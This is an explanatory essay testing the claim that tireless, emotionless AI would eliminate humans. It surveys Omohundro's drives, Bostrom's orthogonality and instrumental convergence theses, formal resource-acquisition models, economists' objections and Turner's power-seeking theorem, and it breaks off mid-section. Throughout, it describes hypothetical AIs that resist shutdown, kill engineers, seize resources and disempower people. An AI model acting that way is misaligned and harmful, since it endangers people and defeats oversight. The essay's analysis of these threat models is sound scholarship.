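# Would AI systems that outperform people, and need no sleep or feelings, be driven to eliminate human activity?

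## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that used to need human thought, such as writing, planning and calculating. They can run around the clock if they have electricity and working hardware. People sleep for about a third of their lives, stop to eat, fall ill, and have moods that slow them down. This difference leads to a common fear that once machines do most things better than people, they will see human needs as wasted time and get rid of people for being inefficient.

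The comparison behind the fear is at least 150 years old. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) quotes an imaginary treatise on machines, which remarks that a machine is brisk when a man is weary and "needs no slumber, when man must sleep or drop".

The historian Yuval Noah Harari drew the same contrast in *Nexus* (2024), his book on information networks, and a review in the newspaper Dawn notes his emphasis on digital networks that are always on. In an interview about the book on The Rich Roll Podcast, *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), he described people as organic beings who live by cycles of day and night and have to rest. AIs have no such cycles, and he saw a tug of war over which side would have to adapt to the other. His example, which he also gave to Big Think, is the stock market. Wall Street trades only from Monday to Friday, 9:30 to 4, so if a war breaks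 out at five past four on a Friday, prices don't react until Monday. Human bankers can never relax in a market that is always active.

Harari worries here about exhaustion and loss of control, but he does not predict that machines will get rid of people for being slow. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak came much closer to the full claim in 2015, when he told the Australian Financial Review that once machines think faster than people, "they'll get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently" (reported by ITPro in *Wozniak: AI is bad news for humans*).

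### Four steps

The claim sounds like a single thought, but it has four parts, and someone could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Machines do not need sleep, food or feelings.
2. Because of this, they produce more than people do per hour, or per joule of energy.
3. A machine guided by efficiency has a reason to remove whatever is less efficient.
4. Such a machine would have the power to do so.

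The section on whether sleep, food and emotion are wasted time tests steps one and two. Most of the disagreement is over step three, and the sections on the indifferent optimiser and on efficiency as no reason for removal present opposing arguments about it. The section on trade covers whether people would be worth keeping even if step two were entirely true, and the one on sparing people covers how much a machine would give up by leaving them alone. The section on how existing systems treat people who are slower or in the way gives evidence on step three. The section on competition covers how people might lose their place because firms and states compete, even if no machine ever had a reason of its own to remove them.

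These sections all grant step four for the sake of argument. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues for it, and means a literal defeat of humanity rather than subtle manipulation. Many readers will doubt that. But power matters to this fear only if step three holds, since a machine that could remove people but had no reason to would not do it for efficiency.

### Three meanings of "elimination"

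Wozniak spoke of getting rid of slow humans in order to run companies. Taken literally, that is a prediction that people will lose their jobs and their say in how firms operate. Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, starts from the same missing needs (AI workers will not sleep, eat, take holidays or spend time with family) and concludes that people will find it very hard to compete with them for work. A post on a course blog at Bucknell University (2026), summarising a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes much further, moving within a few lines from machines that aim at efficiency to machines that wipe out humanity. The word "eliminate" covers all of these very different predictions.

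In its most extreme sense, eliminating human activity means killing people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that values only calculating the decimals of pi. If it expected to calculate more decimals with humanity destroyed, it would turn against people.

Eliminating human activity can also mean taking the resources people live on. The essay *But why would the AI kill us* points out that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. A machine that harvested this energy for its own projects would take the human food supply, whether or not it aimed to kill anyone.

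Eliminating human activity can also mean displacing people from work and decisions. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari calls the film image of a robot revolt misleading. He worries instead about AIs inside banks, companies and universities that decide who gets a loan, who gets a job, and who is admitted and with what grades. Applicants would still be alive and might be well fed, but they would have no person to persuade.

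One of these outcomes can lead to another. For example, people who live on wages alone may starve if the wages stop. But pensioners can eat without having jobs, so each link needs its own argument. Evidence that machines will take over office work is not by itself evidence that they will take over farmland.

### Efficiency is a ratio

Efficiency is the amount of a chosen output produced per unit of a chosen input, so it can't be calculated until both are specified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human translator finishes 10 pages in an eight-hour day and eats food containing 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, while a machine finishes 60 pages in 24 hours and uses 24 kilowatt-hours. The machine is twice as efficient per hour of work, at 2.5 pages against 1.25, and six times as efficient per calendar day. But the translator is more efficient per kilowatt-hour, at about 4.2 pages against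 2.5. The choice of output matters too. If the output is a good night's sleep, the machine's efficiency is zero on all three measures because it doesn't sleep.

The claim that "people are inefficient" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are inefficient at. The Bucknell post states that a machine intelligence's "ultimate goal is to be efficient and maximize output", but doesn't name the output. Bostrom illustrates the problem with the mechanised loom. It made textile production more economically efficient, but the handloom weavers who fought it may still have had good reasons, because it threatened to make their skills worthless. He concludes that the costs and benefits of a technology have to be measured against what some specified agent values.

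Bostrom also borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as though attractiveness were a property of the woman that any creature would notice. Assuming that any machine would consider sleep a waste is the same sort of mistake, because sleep is a waste to an employer who pays by the hour but may be one of the things the sleeper works for.

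### Goals, expected utility and opportunity cost

An agent's goals can be final, meaning it wants them for their own sake, or instrumental, meaning it wants them only as a means to something else. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal. Efficiency is nearly always instrumental too, since getting more output per unit of input is useful only to an agent that wants the output.

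The standard way to make this exact is the expected-utility maximiser, an idealised agent that gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted total. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes.

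Suppose a factory controller's utility is the number of paperclips made this week. It can leave the old equipment running, which gives 100 paperclips for certain, or overhaul it, which gives a 60% chance of 200 paperclips and a 40% chance of none. The first action has an expected utility of 100. The second has 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, so the controller overhauls the equipment.

Suppose the overhaul would also cut off the electricity to a nearby village. The controller's choice stays the same, because its utility function has no term for the village. In the debate covered in the following chapters, indifference means giving something zero weight, for or against. If the designers had made the village's loss of power count as a loss of 30 paperclips, the overhaul would score 120 − 30 = 90, and the controller would keep the old equipment. Its intelligence, speed and lack of sleep are the same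 in both cases.

A maximiser can also keep consuming resources for a very modest goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99% sure that it counted correctly and that they all meet the specification. Another check could raise this to 99.9%. The gain is tiny, but if the agent has no better use for the resources, checking again has higher expected utility than stopping, and the same is true of the check after that. A satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough by its own standard, would stop after the first count.

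The condition "nothing better to do with the resources" refers to opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose a megawatt-hour of electricity now heats homes but could instead make 500 paperclips, or pump water that would indirectly yield 200. For an agent that values only paperclips, the opportunity cost of heating the homes is 500 paperclips, not 700, because the electricity could be used for only one of the alternatives. If an agent values warm homes more than paperclips, making the paperclips has the higher opportunity cost, because the homes lose their heat.

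With these terms, step three becomes a comparison we can check. A maximiser has a reason to remove people if EU(remove) is greater than EU(leave alone) by its own utility function, including any utility lost in carrying out the removal. Human slowness can affect this comparison only through what people use up, what they produce, and what weight, if any, the agent gives them.

### Whether intelligence settles the goal

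All of this would matter less if every sufficiently intelligent system ended up with the same goals, but Bostrom argues that this need not happen. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, whatever its intelligence. He pictures intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles, so an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

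The natural objection is that a highly intelligent being would come to understand what is right, and that this understanding would move it to act. David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom does not want to depend on it. He replies that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent being might not have those beliefs. It might also be possible to build a powerful planning system that has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

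Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that such a man could still be an excellent planner. The paper contains little to refute a reader who thinks that true intelligence includes knowing what is worth wanting. But Bostrom can fairly reply that skill at planning is the part that matters for predicting what a machine will do.

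The thesis is also only about what is possible. It gives no probability that a given machine will have a given goal, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that a chosen goal would be easy to install. In 2012 he made a separate and weaker claim about engineering, guessing that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

Even so, Bostrom's thesis counts against the popular fear as much as the popular reassurance, because if it is right, intelligence guarantees neither impatience with people nor concern for them. Wozniak has held both views. He first warned that intelligent machines would become impatient with slow people. Some time later he said he no longer feared being replaced. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes his reason, which was that the robots would be so smart that "they'll know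 they have to keep nature", and humans are part of nature.

### Drives without feelings

A system without feelings can be "driven" in the technical sense used by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, whose list of drives is the starting point for the case that an indifferent machine would remove people. He defines drives, in a passage Bostrom quotes, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A chess program, for example, protects its queen in almost every game because the lines of play in which it loses her usually score worse. It does this without fear. To make it throw the queen away, a programmer would have to change how it scores positions.

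Bostrom thinks "drive" is an unfortunate word because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, though filing them is useful for a wide range of human ends. The absence of feelings therefore matters much less than either side of the popular argument supposes. A machine without emotions could not be irritated by people who need eight hours' sleep, but it would not need to be irritated to act against them. The pi-calculating system in Bostrom's example would cooperate with people as long as it expected cooperation to produce the most decimals, and would stop when it expected something else to produce more, without any change in its goal.

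## The view that an indifferent optimiser would remove people

The best-known case for this view starts with a chess-playing robot. In a 2008 conference talk, published as a transcript (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), Omohundro told AI researchers that unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have since developed the idea into a general argument that a powerful machine with no concern for people would remove them. This is the most developed defence of step three of the popular fear, but in this argument the machine removes people for a different reason.

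### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. He then works out what else the robot would do to raise its expected number of wins.

A robot designed to win games would protect itself, because it can't win if it is unplugged. If it predicts that a particular engineer will keep trying to unplug it, killing the engineer may be the plan with the most expected wins, and its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

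The robot would also acquire resources. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Acquiring resources early would let it use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways of getting what others have. The robot would use whichever of these produced the most expected wins.

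Finally, the robot would try to make better use of the resources it already had. Once it discovered a faster search algorithm, it could use it in every later game, so it would benefit more from finding one sooner. Omohundro (2007) had listed efficiency first among four drives, and said it would lead to data compression and atomically precise structures.

The efficiency drive applies only to resources the robot controls, so a robot could keep rewriting its own algorithms without hurting anyone. People are in danger when the acquisition drive leads the robot to take control of land, electricity or matter that they are using, because the robot then looks for the best use of those too.

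Omohundro expects real systems to behave like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep buying tickets from one city to the next without ending up better off by its own standards. According to a theorem that he traces to John von Neumann, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way must act as if it maximises some expected utility. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would find and remove its own inconsistencies. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent with incoherent beliefs about probabilities loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or never bets. A perfectly consistent agent could still care a great deal about leaving people alone.

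### The resource balance principle

Omohundro adds the resource balance principle, under which a system should divide resources so that the marginal contributions of all its parts are equal. A part's marginal contribution is the extra expected utility from giving it one more unit of a resource. If one part would contribute more than another, the system gains by moving resources to it.

Suppose the chess robot has six units of electricity to divide between searching through positions and studying openings, and each extra unit it spends on either helps less than the one before.

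| Unit of electricity | Extra wins a year from search | Extra wins a year from studying openings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 35 |
| Second | 40 | 20 |
| Third | 30 | 8 |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 |
| Fifth | 10 | 2 |

With three units each, search adds 120 wins and study adds 63, for a total of 183. Moving one unit from study to search loses 8 wins and gains 20, raising the total to 195. The last unit in each activity now adds 20 wins. Moving another would lose 20 and gain only 10, so the robot stops there.

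Studying openings is less productive than search, at 27.5 wins per unit of electricity against 35, but the robot doesn't stop studying. It only reduces the electricity for study until the last unit used there adds as many wins as the last unit used for search.

Suppose a seventh unit of electricity heats the home of a human chess tutor whose lessons add 6 wins a year. Using that unit for search would add 10 wins, so the robot cuts off the tutor's heating. If the lessons added 12 wins, it would leave the heating on. Omohundro states the principle for the parts of a single system, but a robot that could take the tutor's electricity would have the same reason to compare the ways of using it. The tutor's need for sleep would change the robot's decision only if it reduced the value of the lessons from above 10 wins to below 10.

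### Why the particular goal matters so little

Bostrom generalises this beyond chess. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology (in which he includes efficiency) and acquiring resources.

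Bostrom thinks we can't assume that a machine with no one to impress would stop acquiring resources once it had enough to run its own mind, because a technologically mature machine could turn almost any matter into more computers, backup systems or defences. Expansion would also take very little effort, since a probe that can copy itself needs to be built and launched only once, and its copies could then colonise much of the observable universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet would have a reason to collect material elsewhere, to defend the planet and to calculate better ways of using it.

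How strong does the demand for resources have to be? Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule of energy it can get. For every plan π₁ there must be another plan π₂ that uses one more joule and satisfies

E[U | π₂] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the expected utility of following plan π. This is what open-ended demand means. Making paperclips satisfies the condition, and so does making diamonds. Keeping one button pressed for as long as possible satisfies it too, because more fortifications could raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. So does building a happy civilisation, which could always be slightly bigger or happier. Open-ended demand can't be enough to doom people, then, since a machine devoted to their welfare would have it as well.

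Arbital also limits the claim to most goals by default, so engineers could deliberately build an exception. They would need to give the machine both a task it could finish with bounded effort in a bounded region and a penalty for side effects. A modest target is not enough on its own, because the machine may keep working after reaching it, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that endlessly rechecks its 32 paperclips.

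Another limit is that an action can help with a goal without being the best way to achieve it. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but so would a $400 one. Likewise, even if people's land would be useful to a machine, the argument holds only if removing them would serve the machine's goal better than trading with them.

Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to collect resources or faces rivals of similar power. His argument applies most clearly to a single superintelligence that nobody can oppose. The next section covers attempts to prove mathematically that gaining power is useful for most goals, along with their critics.

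### Whether people could be useful enough to keep

One hopeful reply is that the machine's goal might happen to require people. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought an AI that preferred simplicity would love people because they are good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI hopes for something similar from an AI that values truth and curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reasoning in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

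They test it on an AI that loves symmetry, because "symmetry" sounds less noble than "truth" and so is less likely to mislead. People have roughly symmetrical bodies and make very symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. But the machine could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, or build factories that produce symmetrical objects faster than human civilisation does.

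Suppose its idea of symmetry is so peculiar that only human bodies satisfy it. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical people possible. The machine would do better to clone the most symmetrical person, or engineer new ones, and store them wherever they took up least space. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg farming. We keep hens alive because we have no more efficient way to make eggs, but farmers who care mainly about the number of eggs keep them in very unpleasant conditions because this is cheapest. Farmers have also bred hens to lay faster, and some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk.

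People who object to how egg farms treat chickens put pressure on the farms because they care about chickens as well as cheap eggs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that a machine would likewise have to care about people "at least a little" to keep them alive and well. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* also warns against trusting clever reasons why a paperclip maximiser would be kind, comparing them to telling your boss that your pay rise would be good for the company.

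The hens are a favourable case, and so a good test, because they produce something people want and nothing else produces it more cheaply. Their usefulness has kept them alive but has not given them freedom or comfort. If a machine kept people as a farmer keeps hens, the people would survive but lose control of their lives.

The argument that the machine would replace people is weaker, because it depends on what the machine can do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that synthetic meat is still a hard engineering problem, and that cows would be much rarer if we were better at rearranging atoms. So a machine with limited technology might keep people for a long time because it had no better substitute. Arbital similarly concedes that a paperclip maximiser would not necessarily tear down a working paperclip factory for its materials.

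There is also one kind of goal for which people are the most efficient solution. If an AI's goal is for people to live as they wish, a factory full of symmetrical objects does nothing to achieve it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares put so much weight on an AI caring about people directly.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, argues that not every kind of care would be enough. It imagines a machine that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The machine might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. The piece presents these as examples rather than predictions. They show only that care can go wrong in many ways, not how likely each one is.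 In several of them people would still be alive, so they are mostly reasons to doubt that people would be free and well.

### How an indifferent machine could kill people

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He has three reasons for thinking so.

The simplest reason for an indifferent optimiser to remove people is that they and the living things around them contain useful matter and energy. The Sun has vastly more of both, but a machine with open-ended demand would still gain by harvesting the forests too, as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses.

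*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that an average square metre of land has about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass and receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Burning all the biomass would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, which is a fairly small gain for a machine that plans to stay for years. The land is worth more because the sunlight keeps coming, so people could lose their farmland to solar panels.

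Soares's next reason is that a machine's large projects could ruin the human habitat even if the machine had no use for human bodies or the Earth. If it enclosed the Sun in a shell of collectors, the Earth would freeze. This would require engineering on an enormous scale, and a machine that cared slightly about people could let a little light through. A later section discusses how much the machine would give up by doing so.

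Soares's last reason is that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival with different goals. He thinks it would probably be easier for the first one to dismantle humanity than to make every piece of infrastructure safe against whatever people built next.

This is a reason to attack people even if their land is worthless, but it does not clearly favour killing them. The machine could confiscate computer chips and destroy the factories that make them. People would then lose their say over technology but might survive. Whether the machine would stop there depends on how reliably it could prevent people from starting again and how much effort that would take, since an indifferent machine would have no reason to make an extra effort to spare them.

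### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would leave alone a region it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there, and may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can include energy, matter and technology.

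The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions in their final states:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. The agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value for every possible state of that region, whether it is a city or a crater.

A null action is one that produces no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may need resources at first but causes no permanent loss of them and gains something new. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build and later return that energy. A "free lunch" needs no outside resources.

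Suppose the agent's best strategy takes nothing from a region it is indifferent to, but a cheap lunch is available there that uses only resources the strategy leaves spare. The agent could add the cheap lunch without changing what happens elsewhere, and its utility would stay the same because it doesn't care about the region. So at least one of its best strategies takes resources from there. This is the first theorem, and it is weak because another equally good strategy may leave the region alone.

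The second theorem adds the assumption that the resources would be useful. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources the agent needs to get more than *u* elsewhere, then all of its best strategies take resources from the region.

The third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be the difference between its utilities for the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes the region's resources if they would let it get more than *u* + Δ elsewhere. Suppose the chess robot can win 1,000 games without a certain valley's resources and 1,200 with them. If the difference between the valley's best and worst states is worth 150 wins to the robot, it takes the resources, because 1,200 is more than 1,150. If the difference is worth 300 wins, the theorem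 doesn't determine what the robot does. It would leave the valley alone if taking the resources lost it more than 200 wins' worth of what it valued there.

So an agent could have these reasons to leave a region alone:

- No plan for extracting resources pays for itself with what the agent can spare.
- The extra resources would not improve its results anywhere else.
- It values the region's present state by more than it would gain from the resources.

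An indifferent agent can have only the first two reasons to leave people alone, and an agent with open-ended demand will rarely have the second. The first still applies if people can make the agent lose more than it would gain by taking their resources. The agent also has a reason to trade for as long as trade gets it more than force would, which the section on trade examines.

The theorems do not show that the agent would remove people, because even putting one solar panel in an empty desert counts as taking resources from a region. To show complete destruction, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning any digit, which permanently turns it into an X. It can also spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but only in certain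 regions.

Suppose an agent wants 1s in a region that reads 000 and is indifferent to a region where people live, which reads 101. To change one digit, it must burn, or use up, another. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn a digit in the region it cares about, and ends up with a single 1 there. If it burns all three of the people's digits, it can change 000 to 111. In general, if there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, every best strategy burns all the digits in the region the agent is indifferent to, or all but one.

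An agent that cares about the region may still fail to preserve it. If the agent gives some weight to 1s there, it turns digits into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. People who wanted the region to stay 101 would lose it. The formal model matches the example of the hens, whose owners care about something in the henhouse other than how the hens would like to live.

The Bit Universe result is so stark partly because burning a digit takes no resources and the digits can't resist. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple and that perfect maximisation would require a nearly omniscient agent. Real systems have to use approximations. The model therefore describes what a powerful maximiser would do if it could find a way, but can't be used to predict when a particular machine would find one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say explicitly that it does not show that powerful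 AI systems are necessarily dangerous. They suggest either not building maximisers or giving them goals that include what people value.

### Would it help if people never slept?

We can test how much this view depends on human inefficiency by changing one assumption at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maximiser could get 500 paperclips a year by building on an inhabited valley. If it left the inhabitants there, they would make 40 a year for it, working whenever they were awake. The maximiser is indifferent to them and they cannot resist, so it takes the valley.

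Now suppose that the inhabitants never sleep, so they work 24 hours a day instead of 16 and make 60 paperclips. The machine still takes the valley, because 60 is much less than 500. The inhabitants take up the same land and contain the same useful matter. They might even be more of a threat, since they would have more time to work on a rival machine.

Sleep could still be decisive in a narrow range of cases. If the valley were worth only 50 paperclips to the machine, it would keep the sleepless inhabitants and remove the ones who slept. Even then, it would be comparing what people produce with what their resources could produce instead, so it would also remove tireless workers on valuable land and leave very slow ones on land it couldn't use.

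Changing the other assumptions matters more. If the machine values the inhabitants' lives as they are more than the 460 paperclips it would gain, it leaves them alone, however long they sleep. If it has a bounded task and a penalty for side effects, it may finish without needing the valley. In both cases it can still favour efficient algorithms as strongly as before. The argument therefore depends on indifference, open-ended demand for resources, and the power to take them easily.

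The argument's weak point is its assumption that a real machine would be indifferent. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that we should expect "callous indifference" from a future superintelligence unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. A fictional optimist in the essay objects that people and current language models are evidence against this. The theorems cannot settle the dispute because they take the agent's utility function as given.

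Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that would take people's land for its own uses, however productive those people were. Becoming more productive would protect people only if it made them more valuable to the machine than anything else it could do with the resources they use. In the popular version of the fear, the machine objects to inefficiency itself. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine whose final goal is to abolish slowness, but nothing in these writers' arguments suggests that machines would tend to have that goal.

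## The view that efficiency gives a machine no reason to remove anyone

Economists treat efficiency as a way of ranking means to an end that somebody has already chosen. If they are right, efficiency alone gives a machine no reason to remove people, since the machine needs some other goal before it can tell an efficient action from a wasteful one. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar point about intelligence. Philosophers have also questioned the mathematics behind the claim that almost any goal would lead a machine to seek power.

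### Ends and means

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson describes this as still the most widely used definition of the subject in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* (2020). Robbins left the choice of ends to others. He wrote that ends "may be noble or they may be base", and that economics applies when achieving some of them means giving up others (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

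Paul Heyne, who taught economics at the University of Washington, took this further in his encyclopedia entry on efficiency for Econlib. He thought the term "technical efficiency" was meaningless, because every physical process puts out as much energy as it takes in. An engineer who calls one machine more efficient than another is counting only the useful work, and somebody has to decide what is useful.

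Heyne then asks whose valuations should count. In a market, the valuations that count are those of people willing and able to pay. His example is a mountain in Pennsylvania where hunters used to shoot hawks, which they regarded as vermin because hawks ate chickens. In the 1930s a small group of hawk lovers bought the mountain and made it a sanctuary. By the monetary measure, a sanctuary was now the mountain's most efficient use, although the hawks had not become more productive.

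But the hawks had no money, and were safe only because someone with money liked them. Critics of economic efficiency imagine a rich dowager who outbids a hungry baby's mother for milk to wash her diamonds in. Heyne thought the example strained, because markets nearly always get milk to the baby as well, but he accepted that efficiency is not the highest good. If machines controlled most of the money, the efficient use of a field would be whichever use they bid the most for, and people could lose the field without anyone wishing them harm. So the economists' argument rules out efficiency as a motive for removing people, but it doesn't guarantee that people could make a living.

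### Intelligence and motives

In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people often want to dominate rivals and pile up resources because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive. An engineered machine could just as easily think like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker had made the same argument in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

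This view answers Wozniak's prediction well, since thinking faster than people would not by itself give a machine a reason to remove them. It answers Bostrom less well, because he agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals, and the pi-calculating machine in his example has no wish to dominate anyone.

Pinker also rejects stories about indifferent machines, such as one that floods a town because its only instruction was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these stories self-refuting because a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would not misunderstand its instructions so badly, and he thinks that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But this is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. A machine could fully understand that its owners wanted the town to stay dry without wanting that itself. Pinker's argument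 is stronger when he points out that engineers develop technology gradually, design it to meet several goals and test it before use. How well that would work for a very capable machine is an empirical question.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the European-funded research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to Omohundro's chess robot example. A chess program searches through moves that its programmers have defined, so its goal has no meaning outside the game. More computing power would make it better at chess but wouldn't lead it to rob banks. The post concedes that this argument doesn't hold for a system with a wider range of actions. It says that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The objection therefore applies to ordinary chess programs, but not to a system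 that can send emails, spend money and run code.

### One person, one machine and 1,100 watts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person makes 1 unit of a product an hour from 100 watts of power, and a machine makes 100 units an hour from 1,000 watts, which is ten times as much per watt. The site's controller could leave things as they are, or remove the person and do one of two things with the person's 100 watts.

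| Arrangement | Watts used | Units an hour | Units an hour per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the person and the machine | 1,100 | 101 | 0.092 |
| Remove the person and leave the power idle | 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 |
| Remove the person and run equally good machines on the power | 1,100 | 110 | 0.100 |

If the controller wants the highest output per watt, it removes the person even if the power then sits idle. If it wants the highest total output, leaving the power idle would only lose 1 unit an hour. Giving the power to more machines would add 10 units an hour and lose 1, so removing the person would raise total output if the removal used up less than 9 units an hour. If the removal used up output only once, and the controller expected to use the power for 1,000 hours, the removal could take any amount less than 9,000 units and still raise total output.

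A controller that maximises output per watt would remove inefficient machines as well as people. Suppose the site also has a newer machine that makes 60 units an hour from 500 watts, or 0.12 per watt. The controller would switch off the older machine because it brings down the average, even though the site would lose 100 units an hour. It would end up running only the most efficient machine, at whatever setting gave the most output per watt, and probably no one would want to buy a controller that did this. It would also gain little by taking anyone's farmland, since adding a second, equally efficient machine would leave the ratio unchanged.

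The person lowers the ratio only if the controller counts the person's 100 watts as an input. If it counts only the power its machines draw, the person's 1 unit an hour adds to output but not to input, so removing the person would lower the ratio from 0.101 to 0.100.

A controller that maximises the total removes someone only if

value of the freed inputs > lost output + cost of removal

In the example this means 10 > 1 + cost. If the site had no spare machines to run on the freed power, that power would be worth nothing, and the controller would keep even a very slow worker for the 1 unit an hour they produce. Comparative advantage is also relevant because the person might be worth more in a different job.

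Now suppose the controller counts the person's rest and enjoyment as output, along with the product, and values them at 12 units an hour. The person then contributes 13 units an hour from 100 watts, while machines would contribute only 10 from the same power, so removing the person would be a loss even if it took no resources. The person is now more efficient than the original machine, at 0.13 units per watt against 0.10, despite working no faster and needing just as much sleep as before.

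### What Turner's theorem proves

The result in this example depends on the controller's goal. The case for an indifferent optimiser doesn't depend on a particular goal, because it rests on the claim that power and resources would help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of that claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021).

They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. The world has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

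A state gives an agent more power if the agent could do better from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state. The fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

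Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

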